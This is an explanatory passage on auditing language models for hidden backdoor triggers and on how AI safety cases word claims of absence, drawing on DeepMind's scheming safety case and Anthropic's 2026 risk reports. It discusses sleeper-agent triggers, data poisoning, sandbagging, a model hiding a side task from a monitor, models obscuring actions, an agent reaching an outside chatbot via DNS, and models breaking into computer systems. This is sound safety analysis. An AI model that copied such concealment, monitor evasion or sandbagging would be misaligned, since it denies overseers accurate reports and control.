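When a model accepts too many inputs to check, its operator can put it inside a system that accepts fewer. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer questions that customers build from five menus, each with 20 options. The system can produce only 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, different prompts. At a million prompts a second, an auditor could measure a feature's value on all of them in about three seconds. Generating and judging the answers would take longer, but might still be practical.

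If none of the prompts activates the feature, the auditor can say that no request made through these menus activates it. This is a claim about the system, because the menus limit the prompts without changing the model's internals. A prompt that the menus can't produce might still activate the feature. If someone copies the weights or adds a comment box, the claim no longer covers every prompt the model can receive.

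The list also has to include everything the system adds to the prompt. Suppose the company's system inserts the date automatically, and its model is one of the sleeper agents triggered by the year 2024. An audit in December 2023 could test all 3.2 million prompts and find nothing, yet the backdoor could activate on New Year's Day. The auditor would have to test every date on which the system might run, or the company would have to stop inserting the date. Retrieved documents and web search results are a bigger problem because nobody can list them in advance.

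Operators can allow some free text if they limit it strictly. If every request must be three words from an approved list of 1,000, there are a billion possible prompts, which would take about 17 minutes to run. Few people would want a chatbot this limited, but the restriction might suit a model that sorts parts in a warehouse or fills in a standard form.

A filter for dangerous prompts offers much weaker support. It lets through everything it doesn't recognise, so the set of permitted inputs remains too large to check. Großmann describes a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A list of approved inputs avoids this problem because it doesn't have to recognise every bad prompt.

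Pérez-Acle makes a similar proposal for programs written by AI agents. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must run and none that it must refuse. It can reject all other programs, including some harmless ones, so it doesn't have to classify every possible program. Restricting prompts has the same drawback, because the system will turn away many requests that the model could have answered safely.

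### Documenting where the model came from

Records of a model's origin can instead provide evidence about whether anyone had the opportunity to plant a trigger. A developer might keep a copy of every training document, record who could change the data and the weights, and use a digital fingerprint to show that the released weights are the ones training produced. If those records are complete and accurate, they support the claim that nobody planted a trigger through the channels they cover.

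Examining the training data can help where inspecting the weights can't. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might let a defender find a trigger even if it is well hidden in the finished model. In Gaperon's case, someone with the training data could look for the doctored samples without guessing the Latin phrases. They would still need a way to recognise the samples, but the training documents are finite in number and the developer has a list of them.

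Data records aren't enough by themselves, since an attacker can change a model without touching its training data. One attack Liu and Zhang tested edits the weights of an existing LoRA directly. Even a perfect archive of that LoRA's training images wouldn't reveal the edit, so the developer also has to document what happened to the weights after training.

Restricting inputs and documenting a model's origin can each help where the other is missing. If users can only choose prompts from a menu, those prompts can be checked even if nobody knows who trained the model. When users can type anything, good records can still support a claim that nobody deliberately tampered with the model, but they can't rule out a trigger that it learned by accident.

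## Wording the claim in a safety case

An operator who restricts inputs to a menu can justify a different conclusion from one who has only sampled customers' prompts, and a safety case has to make clear which conclusion it relies on. Suppose the reviewer of the Gaperon model opens a draft safety case and finds this sentence:

> Interpretability analysis confirms the model has no other triggers.

The sentence is based on two results. The auditors drew 300,000 prompts at random from customer traffic, and none of them made the model change language. They also searched the model's internals with a method that had found 45 of 60 planted triggers and flagged 10% of clean models. The search found only the French-switching phrase, which they already knew about. Both results are worth reporting, but neither confirms the sentence.

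### Where the missing step usually sits

AI developers often set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a statement about the world, evidence as data that bears on it, and an argument as the inference that connects them. Many arguments also need a side-claim, which states why the inference works.

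In one of their examples, a company claims it can take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. The whole process takes seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Once the company writes down this condition, the side-claim, a critic can ask whether it is true.

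The draft sentence moves from the evidence that the search found nothing new to the claim that there is nothing new to find. It omits the side-claim that the search would have found any other trigger, which is also the unspoken premise in the argument about the elder brother. This premise is easy to miss when an author attaches evidence directly to a claim. Feakins and colleagues object to an AI safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. They complain more generally that such cases present a system as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers rely on a record of the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, as well as on tests.

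Authors can also omit this step when they divide a claim into parts. "No phrase triggers, no topic triggers and no date triggers" implies "no triggers" only if there are no other kinds. In their checklist, Barrett and colleagues ask for an explicit completeness claim wherever an argument relies on having identified all the relevant cases.

Reviewers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater, and there are three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the discovery that "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches the model to German. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as the discovery that the 300,000 prompts are slight variations on 300. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why it doesn't support the claim. The reviewer of feature 62731 faced an undercutting defeater because someone had already removed every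 trigger from the file the reviewer searched. Searches that find nothing are especially open to undercutting, because even a careful and accurately logged search may have had no chance of finding a trigger.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest way to word an empty search is as a search report:

> We ran 300,000 prompts from March's customer traffic through version 2.1 and saw no change of language.

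The evidence for this is the log, together with a definition of what the auditors counted as a change of language.

A rate limit goes further, because it is a claim about prompts that nobody tested:

> At 95% confidence, at most 1 in 100,000 prompts from March's customer traffic make version 2.1 change language.

The claim needs to be based on independent random prompts from a named population and a test that recognises the behaviour a trigger would cause. Even then, triggers may still exist, and the claim doesn't limit what someone who knows one can do.

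To claim that triggers of some kind are absent, the auditor has to name the kind and state a confidence:

> We are about 94% confident that version 2.1 has no other trigger that is a fixed phrase of two to five words.

For this claim, the auditor needs a detection rate for planted triggers of that kind, a false-alarm rate, and a reasoned estimate of how likely such a trigger was before the search. The worked example below shows how the 94% is calculated.

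If the auditor can test or prove something about every input in a domain, the claim no longer needs a percentage:

> No request that customers can build from the five menus makes version 2.1 change language.

The evidence is either a complete list of the possible requests, with a definite result for each, or a proof that covers them all. The auditor also has to show that the system accepts nothing else.

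The strongest claim has no limit at all:

> Version 2.1 has no other triggers.

A safety case that claims a model has no hidden triggers would need a proof or an exhaustive test covering every input the model can accept. Researchers have done this for tiny models that pick the largest of four numbers, but nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model.

The order reflects how few exceptions each claim allows, not how much it covers. The claim about menus allows no exceptions, but it doesn't cover any prompt a customer might type. A safety case may therefore need several of these claims.

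| Claim | Main defeaters | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Search report | The auditors tested the wrong version or overlooked a hit | Someone finds an unreported change of language in the log |
| Rate limit | The prompts were not independent, the test misses some changes of language, or real traffic differs from the sample | The traffic changes, or new samples push the limit above the stated rate |
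| Absence of a named kind | Real triggers of that kind are harder to find than planted ones, or the starting estimate has no basis | Someone finds such a trigger, or the search does worse on newly planted ones |
| Absence in a closed domain | The list omits something the system adds to prompts, the proof contains an error, or answers vary between runs | One input in the domain sets off the behaviour, or the system starts accepting new inputs |
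| Unlimited absence | Some inputs lie outside every test and proof | Anyone finds another trigger |

It helps to decide in advance which results would require withdrawing the claim. Suppose the auditors run a second sample of 300,000 prompts and one of them makes the model change language. The 95% limit for both samples together is then about 0.8 in 100,000, so the rate limit can stand. But the auditors now have a trigger to investigate, and the claim that the model has no triggers is false. If two prompts make the model change language, the combined limit rises to about 1.05 in 100,000 and the auditors have to restate the rate limit.

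A change to the model's weights suspends every claim except the search report, which was only ever about the old version.

### Rewriting the sentence

Nearly every word of "Interpretability analysis confirms the model has no other triggers" needs attention. "Interpretability analysis" describes only one of the two pieces of work, since the auditors could have run the 300,000 prompts without looking inside the model. The claim should replace "the model" with a version number, the system prompt and any tools the model can use, and replace "other" with a description of the trigger the auditors already know. It should also specify the behaviour that "triggers" refers to, because a search for changes of language might miss a phrase that made the model write insecure code.

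The auditors have to replace "confirms" with a probability, which requires estimating the chance of a trigger before the search. If that estimate is 2%, finding nothing with this method lowers it to about 0.6%. But the word "other" implies that the model already has one trigger, and whoever planted it may have planted a second, as the makers of Gaperon did, so a starting estimate of 2% would be hard to defend.

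The search itself changes the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the starting estimate. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, an empty result multiplies the odds of a trigger by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f} = \frac{0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.28$$

An auditor who starts at 20% ends at about 6%, and one who starts at 50% ends at about 22%. Because the method was tried on only 60 planted triggers, the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.41. A safety case that reports the factor lets readers who disagree about the starting estimate do their own calculation.

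The known trigger may also make a second one harder to find. The method might keep returning to the French phrase, or rank it so highly that a weaker candidate drops off the list. If each test model had only one planted trigger, the 45 successes don't measure how well the method finds a second trigger while the first is still there. The auditors could check this by planting two triggers in each test model and telling the search team about one of them.

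Next, the auditors write down what they believe to be complete. They can do this for the sample by giving the completeness statement its own node in the argument, with evidence and a named owner:

| Part of the node | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For version 2.1 with the March system prompt, record R lists every prompt in file S after which the answer changed language. File S contains the 300,000 sampled prompts. |
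| Evidence | The saved answers, a language label for each one, and a hand check of 1,000 labels |
| Owner | The head of the audit team, who answers challenges and keeps the node up to date |
| Claims that rely on it | The search report and the rate limit |
| Open doubt | The labelling program may miss an answer that changes language only in its last few words |
| Withdrawn if | Someone finds an unlisted change of language in the saved answers, or the tested weights were not version 2.1 |

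A critic who doubts the labelling program now knows which node to challenge, and the auditors can see which other claims depend on it.

To move from "no other phrase triggers" to "no other triggers", a safety case would need a second completeness node stating that phrases are the only kind of trigger the model could have. Training records might support this for planted triggers, but not for accidental ones. The argument would depend on this claim even if the diagram left it out. The auditors therefore have to keep the narrower claim about phrases, and the rest of the case has to allow for other kinds of trigger.

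### What the rest of the case assumes

A limit on how often a model fails supports a safety claim only if someone also shows that the deployment can tolerate that many failures. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this a separate step. Its hypothetical system is a research agent that learns honesty by debating another AI in front of a human judge. The developer argues that training has reached a stable point at which honest answers win, and that a model at this point makes mistakes in at most a stated fraction of cases. The developer also argues that the error rate will not drift past a second limit during deployment, and that errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

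Buhl and colleagues support the last claim with facts about the setting. One copy of the system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Its operators then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, because several of its parts depend on unsolved research problems. An auditor can still use its structure.

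For the Gaperon example, the assumption might read: "Up to 100 prompts a day may switch the model's language by accident, and anyone who knows a trigger can switch it at will." The 100 comes from applying the rate limit to ten million prompts a day. An operator could reasonably accept this assumption if the only effect is an answer in French.

If the hidden behaviour were insecure code, the operator would need a safeguard that works even when nobody knows the trigger, such as a security check on every program the model writes. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the worst damage from a single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions the model makes before the developer can retrain it, is small compared with everything at stake. If one bad answer could cost at most $50 and retraining took effect after 1,000 answers, an attacker could do at most $50,000 of damage.

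This assumption also needs an owner, who should probably not be the head of the audit team. In established safety practice, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, a risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. That person needs the authority to hold back the release.

The rewritten passage is much longer than the original sentence:

> We know of one phrase, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", that makes version 2.1 change language, and we found no others. None of 300,000 prompts drawn at random from March's customer traffic changed the language, so we have 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100,000 prompts from that traffic would. We also searched the model's internals with a method that had found 45 of 60 planted phrases and flagged 10% of clean models. We put the chance of another phrase trigger at 20% before this search and about 6% after it. We have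 not tested the method on models with two triggers. We make no claim about other kinds of trigger. The deployment has to remain acceptable even if some exist and people use them deliberately.

Suppose somebody then discovers the German phrase. The original sentence is false, and so is anything that depended on it. The auditors have to withdraw the 6% estimate from the rewritten passage and add the phrase to its list of known triggers. Their report of the search is still true, and the rate limit stands unless customers start using the phrase. The risk owner was already told to plan for such a discovery in the last sentence of the passage.

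### What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's case

Safety researchers listed the assumptions behind arguments of this kind before any major developer had published a full one. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer might argue that an AI system cannot scheme, which means pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically. If the argument rests on tests that the model failed, it needs four assumptions:

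- The developer has listed every capability that could lead to harm.
- The tests cover everything on the list, or failure on them reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tests are realistic enough to predict what the model will do in use.
- The testers drew out the model's best performance, and it did not underperform on purpose.

To search for triggers, an auditor similarly has to list the kinds of trigger, plant examples of each, make them resemble real ones and search hard enough to bring out the behaviour. On the first assumption, Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that there was no agreed procedure for ensuring that a list of threats is complete. The alternative in the second assumption is risky for triggers, because a detector that does well on one kind can do badly on another.

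Google DeepMind published a safety case of this type for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

In April 2026, six external reviewers reported on that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The review took about four person-months, with little input from DeepMind. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked the logic step by step, drew a model of the deployed system, worked out how it might cause harm, graded the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show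 that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural wish to show that it was.

The reviewers' first defeater concerns the top-level claim, that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument covers only harm through scheming in a loosely described internal deployment, and the paper's abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers advise DeepMind either to specify the mechanism and setting in the claim or to add arguments covering all the other ways a misaligned model could do harm. They also ask for definitions, because the paper doesn't specify how much harm is severe or whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

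Other defeaters challenge the inference from failed tests to missing abilities. Eleven tasks measured the model's awareness of its situation, but nine of them essentially tested whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. The tasks also tested the language model almost in isolation, whereas the reviewers' diagram of a realistic deployment has 11 components, including memory, tools and monitors. In deployment, a prompt or a stored note could supply information that the model failed to discover on its own during testing.

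The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviours these tasks measure, but weak evidence that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment. They gave the stealth tests the same grades, moderate for the narrow claim and weak for the broad one. They also noted that the argument lacks side-claims, including any that would establish completeness.

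Some of the reviewers' objections are stronger than others. They cite two accidents to challenge the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 disabled 8.5 million computers, and a bad software release in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither accident involved deception, so they count heavily against the broad top-level claim but much less against a version restricted to scheming. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard.

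The reviewers' advice on when a safety case should expire applies directly to claims about triggers. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors within four months, a limit the reviewers call informal because it has no measurable criterion. During those months, the company would also be working to improve planning and other useful abilities that could undermine the argument. The reviewers want developers to name in advance the changes that would reopen the case, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. A trigger audit could add any fine-tuning to that list, since researchers usually plant triggers that way.

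### Can uncertain evidence support a claim of absence?

Some researchers doubt that better wording is enough. Seth and Sankarapu argue that new AI rules call for evidence that outside auditors cannot produce. They rank access on five levels, starting with observing a model's behaviour, and compare the level a rule's evidence requires with the level auditors can normally get. They call the shortfall the audit gap. All seven of the rules and guidelines they discuss in detail have this gap, although they checked only four of the 21 in their full survey against the original legal texts.

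They also call the assurance for a claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. The claim may still be true. They accept behavioural evidence for claims about bias and robustness, but not for claims that deception or hidden objectives are absent.

People who work on confidence in safety cases assume that evidence is always uncertain and that a good case measures the uncertainty. Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish two easily confused probabilities, the one stated in a claim and the probability that the claim is true. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts are right 19 times in 20, the prediction is the claim and 95% is how much to trust it. Similarly, "1 in 100,000" is part of the rate limit being claimed, and a reader still has to ask how far to trust the argument for it. A developer can often raise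 confidence by making a weaker claim.

Confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. The example about taking a model offline has seven parts that need a probability, and for 95% confidence in the conclusion each of them has to be about 99.3% certain. The rate limit needs at least four things to be true: the statistical limit holds, the sample matches real traffic, the test notices changes of language, and the deployed weights are the ones the auditors tested. If the auditors treat each as 95% certain, multiplying gives 81%. A more cautious method subtracts the doubts:

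$$P(\text{claim}) \geq 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) = 1 - 4 \times 0.05 = 80\%$$

Barrett, Fox and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the method that multiplies probabilities requires it. The other method works without it because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related.

Of 19 practitioners interviewed in one study, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view. The DeepMind reviewers tried a formal method for weighing evidence and found the exercise useful, but they could not use the results directly. They reported words such as "weak" and "moderate" instead of probabilities because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The method's developers advise using the totals to compare arguments or find weak points.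 On that advice, the 80% is most useful for showing that the auditors should work on the side-claims, since running more prompts would improve only one of the four parts.

When applied to the five claims, these positions conflict less than they seem to. A search report is acceptable under both. Seth and Sankarapu would add that another team must be able to repeat the search, so a report is fragile if the auditor can't share the prompts or the model, even if everything in it is true.

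Both can also accept a rate limit if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Seth and Sankarapu worry that it may not, which would make its answers to sampled prompts a poor guide to its answers to customers. The auditors can reduce this worry by checking answers to real customers, or by replaying customers' prompts exactly as the system received them. In confidence assessment, this worry is a doubt about the side-claim that the sample matches real traffic.

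They differ most on the absence of a named kind of trigger. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a hidden property leaves the same test record as an absent one. If so, the record multiplies the odds by exactly 1, which leaves them unchanged. Such evidence also has no weight in confidence assessment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend measuring weight by how far the evidence moves the probability, because a high final probability may come almost entirely from the starting estimate.

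For example, in the trigger search, an auditor who starts out 98% confident that there is no other phrase trigger finishes at 99.4%, and one who starts at 80% finishes at 94%. The search contributed only 1.4 percentage points to the higher final figure, compared with 14 to the lower one.

The factor of 0.28 was measured on planted phrases, so it may not apply to the trigger in dispute. It is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary phrase planted by fine-tuning, and Seth and Sankarapu don't show otherwise. But nobody has measured the factor for a model that conceals a goal from its testers, and an auditor who uses 0.28 there is guessing. Seth and Sankarapu list several findings that would change their minds, including that behavioural tests routinely catch hidden objectives before release. The blind audit that identified all three of Anthropic's saboteur models is some evidence for this, but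 those models were not trained to evade the audit.

In a closed domain, behavioural evidence is stronger than Seth and Sankarapu's general position suggests. A model can distinguish a test from real use only by its input. If the auditors test exactly the requests that customers can send, including everything the system adds, the model can't make that distinction, so it can't behave differently in the two. The auditors still have to allow for random variation in its answers. Because the test measures only behaviour, it can't show that the model has no hidden objective, which could be present in the weights without affecting any answer to a menu request.

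Even with evidence from inside the model, a developer still needs to narrow the claim. Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer supports a claim with a probe, an experiment that disables the relevant components, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent auditor would repeat all three and publish the outcome even if they failed. The trial admits only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", where the auditor can check the behaviour on held-back examples. "The model has no hidden objectives" and "the model has no other triggers" would not qualify.

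Seth and Sankarapu's protocol provides no test of the claim that a model has no hidden triggers of any kind. A developer could use confidence assessment to attach a number to that claim, but none of the evidence in the draft safety case concerns kinds of trigger that nobody listed. For those kinds, the number would be the developer's starting estimate.

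## Judging the wording of published risk reports

Published risk reports contain claims of several of these strengths, sometimes in neighbouring sentences. A reviewer can test each sentence by asking what the company searched, what it concluded and what justifies drawing that conclusion from the search. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is a useful first case because the company drew two different conclusions from the same search.

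Section 2.4 of the report covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, could commit sabotage by tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

### One search, two conclusions

Anthropic distinguishes two ways a model could be dangerous. A model with coherent misaligned goals would pursue them across a wide range of ordinary interactions and try to avoid discovery. A model with context-dependent misalignment would adopt a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and would do nothing elsewhere to advance or hide it. A model with a backdoor that makes it do harm belongs in the second group.

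The case against coherent goals has three claims:

1. Models that come out of Anthropic's usual training are relatively unlikely to have such goals.
2. The alignment assessment "found no evidence" of them in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment.

The assessment included simulated scenarios, work on the model's internals, monitoring of early use and tests by outsiders. Claim 2 reports that search. Anthropic then rules out dangerous coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence". Most of the justification for moving from the search to that conclusion comes from Claim 3, which uses the same reasoning as "I would know if I had an elder brother".

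Anthropic does not infer from its empty search that the model has no context-dependent misalignment. It knows of no way to fully rule out new bad behaviour in untested scenarios, and it expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". In the rest of the report, it assumes that rare, undiscovered cases may exist, including in settings that matter for sabotage. This is an open-world reading of the search, and under it the company relies on its safeguards to deal with whatever the search missed.

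A rough calculation shows why the conclusions differ. Suppose a coherent goal affects behaviour in one situation in 20, and the assessors try 200 varied scenarios. The chance that they miss it in all 200 is about 1 in 29,000. If a backdoor activates in one situation in 100,000, the chance that they miss it is 99.8%.

The first figure is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A model with a coherent goal has a reason to behave differently in tests, so Anthropic needs Claim 3 to rule out coherent goals. Claim 3 doesn't help with backdoors, because a model with a backdoor doesn't need any skill at deception to behave normally until someone types the trigger.

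Anthropic makes the same distinction about its interpretability work, which took researchers several person-weeks. It thinks they would likely, though not certainly, have caught a coherent goal that was active in many contexts. It doesn't think they would have caught misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

Some of the wording is less careful. One heading reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", so a reader who quotes it alone repeats an unqualified claim. Anthropic also judges it unlikely that any additional types of failure would contribute significantly to the risks it considers, just before it declines to rule out undiscovered cases. It cites its testing of many relevant scenarios and its monitoring of many kinds of early use. That evidence supports a claim only about failures that would appear in such settings. A reviewer could ask Anthropic to narrow the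 sentence or to support it with evidence about the safeguards.

### Evidence that the model could not hide a goal

The evidence for Claim 3 includes SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning and 16% when it had to work without written reasoning. Anthropic concludes that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be found out. At 18% per attempt, three independent attempts would all succeed only 0.6% of the time. But the 82% failure rate is not a detection rate, because an attempt can also fail when the model does the side task badly and nobody notices.

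A second test, Subversion Strategy, is closer to the problem of hidden triggers. It is meant to measure whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers never see it, but still at least once in a larger deployment. Anthropic concluded that the test had not drawn out the model's full ability and has no confidence in the results. The report therefore has no usable measurement of the ability that would best defeat a search by sampling.

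Anthropic also tried its auditing methods on models with planted misbehaviour. It says it ran three such exercises but lists four, including the blind audit of the overt saboteurs. In one, an automated audit identified seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. One of the three models it missed quietly underperformed on research, a behaviour Anthropic counts as relevant to sabotage.

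In another exercise, a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four models that researchers had trained to be subtly misaligned. It also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models, as a side effect of their training. Because the review found something concerning in every model, the exercise doesn't show how much we can learn from a review that finds nothing. Anthropic's summary is that its methods caught at least the large majority of the behaviours studied, in models weaker than Opus 4.6, and this wording fits the evidence.

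The report also mentions that Vending-Bench 2, a test not designed to assess alignment, revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have expected based on its main assessment. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is rare direct evidence of what that assessment overlooks.

Claim 1 depends partly on the same premise. Anthropic says it expects a well-behaved model partly because people had used its earlier models widely without seeing signs of coherent misaligned goals. That is evidence only if those models could not have hidden such goals either. If Claim 3 is false, both the prior expectation and the assessment that found nothing become weaker, so they are not independent evidence.

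### METR accepts the search report and doubts the premise

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the same argument as it appeared in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version of March 3, gives a separate verdict on each claim:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
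|---|---|---|
| Usual training is unlikely to produce coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

METR thus accepts the report of the search but not that it is evidence of absence, mainly because it disagrees with Anthropic about how sensitive the assessment was. METR expected models to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial. It also pointed to examples of mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that other behaviours at least as severe might remain undetected. It considered the evidence about the model's ability to hide things limited, because Anthropic hadn't used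 strong methods, such as further training, to test that ability.

Another objection is that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion, so nobody can tell which result would require it to withdraw the claim.

METR could still agree with the overall conclusion because a model with a hidden goal would also have to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and get past the safeguards. But METR added that it would be less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is another inference from an absence, and it supports the conclusion only to the extent that people would have heard about a major incident by then.

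METR's review of an earlier version, dated February 11, raises an objection especially relevant to backdoors. Anthropic had argued that its training gave the model little incentive to develop misaligned goals, focusing on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. METR replied that misalignment could also arise in earlier stages, including pretraining on large amounts of text. Gaperon's makers planted their triggers during pretraining.

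### From "no evidence" to "unlikely to have covert capabilities"

Anthropic stated the premise more explicitly in April, when it assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that earlier models lacked the "covert capabilities" to hide coherent goals reliably across heavy use, so the company would expect to have seen warning signs if any of them had been pursuing such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger step up in ability than previous releases.

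The evidence had also changed. In February, Anthropic knew of no case in which Opus 4.6 appeared to have tried to obscure its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. In April, it acknowledged that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had actively obscured their actions in rare cases. Anthropic noticed those cases, which is some reassurance that it can detect concealment. But they also show that models sometimes attempt it, and nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

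The April update sorts possible sources of misalignment by whether they would leave signs in the data from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Anthropic lists backdoors from data poisoning as detectable. But its description of the detectable group also covers pretraining data, and a search of post-training data would not find doctored pretraining samples like Gaperon's. The undetectable group includes "inductive backdoors", which a model can learn from examples that each look harmless. A reviewer should therefore not take the listing of data poisoning as detectable to mean that Anthropic would expect to detect every backdoor in its data.

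By August, Anthropic had reorganised the argument. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, and makes different claims about different kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | Main claim | Are safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
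| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low | No separate claim |

Anthropic claims absence only in the second row. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so it fills the role that coherent goals had in February. Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, which could be true even if a model had several undiscovered triggers.

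The report's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine deliberately the oversight that Anthropic relies on. This is the completeness premise for pervasive misalignment. A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Let $c$ be the chance that a misaligned model could hide from every check, and $d$ the chance that the checks would catch it if it couldn't. The chance that the checks find nothing in a misaligned model is then

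$$P(\text{empty} \mid \text{misaligned}) = (1-c)(1-d) + c$$

Suppose the prior chance of pervasive misalignment is 5%, the chance that a misaligned model can evade the checks ($c$) is 10%, the chance that the checks catch one that can't ($d$) is 99%, and the checks never raise a false alarm. An empty result then lowers the chance of misalignment to 0.57%. Raising $d$ to 99.9% lowers it only slightly further, to 0.53%, while keeping $d$ at 99% and lowering $c$ to 1% brings it down to 0.10%. Once the checks are fairly good, more testing adds little unless it also shows that the model couldn't have evaded the tests.

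### How strong is the evidence about covert capabilities?

One reason to think current models would struggle to hide a plan is that they do most of their complex reasoning in writing. In February, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, which suggests it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. The model could do some extra computation while processing meaningless filler text, but Anthropic considers this much weaker than step-by-step reasoning. In April, the company assessed Mythos Preview's ability to reason without visible text, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

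METR (2026) tested the defences more directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read their notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This conclusion depends on models having to write their plans down where a monitor can read them. If a later model could plan without doing so, the same experiment would suggest that the monitors are weak.

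Incidents outside the laboratory provide some further support. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot, and monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes.

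However, this evidence has a selection problem because it includes only the incidents that people discovered. It shows that some models conceal their actions badly, but not how many others concealed theirs successfully.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine the argument's premise. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the assessment. And some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Each limitation would undermine a specific step in the argument, so a reader can see which claims would be weaker if it turned out to be true.

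Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in February, "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, and "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the higher rating in August to incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems.

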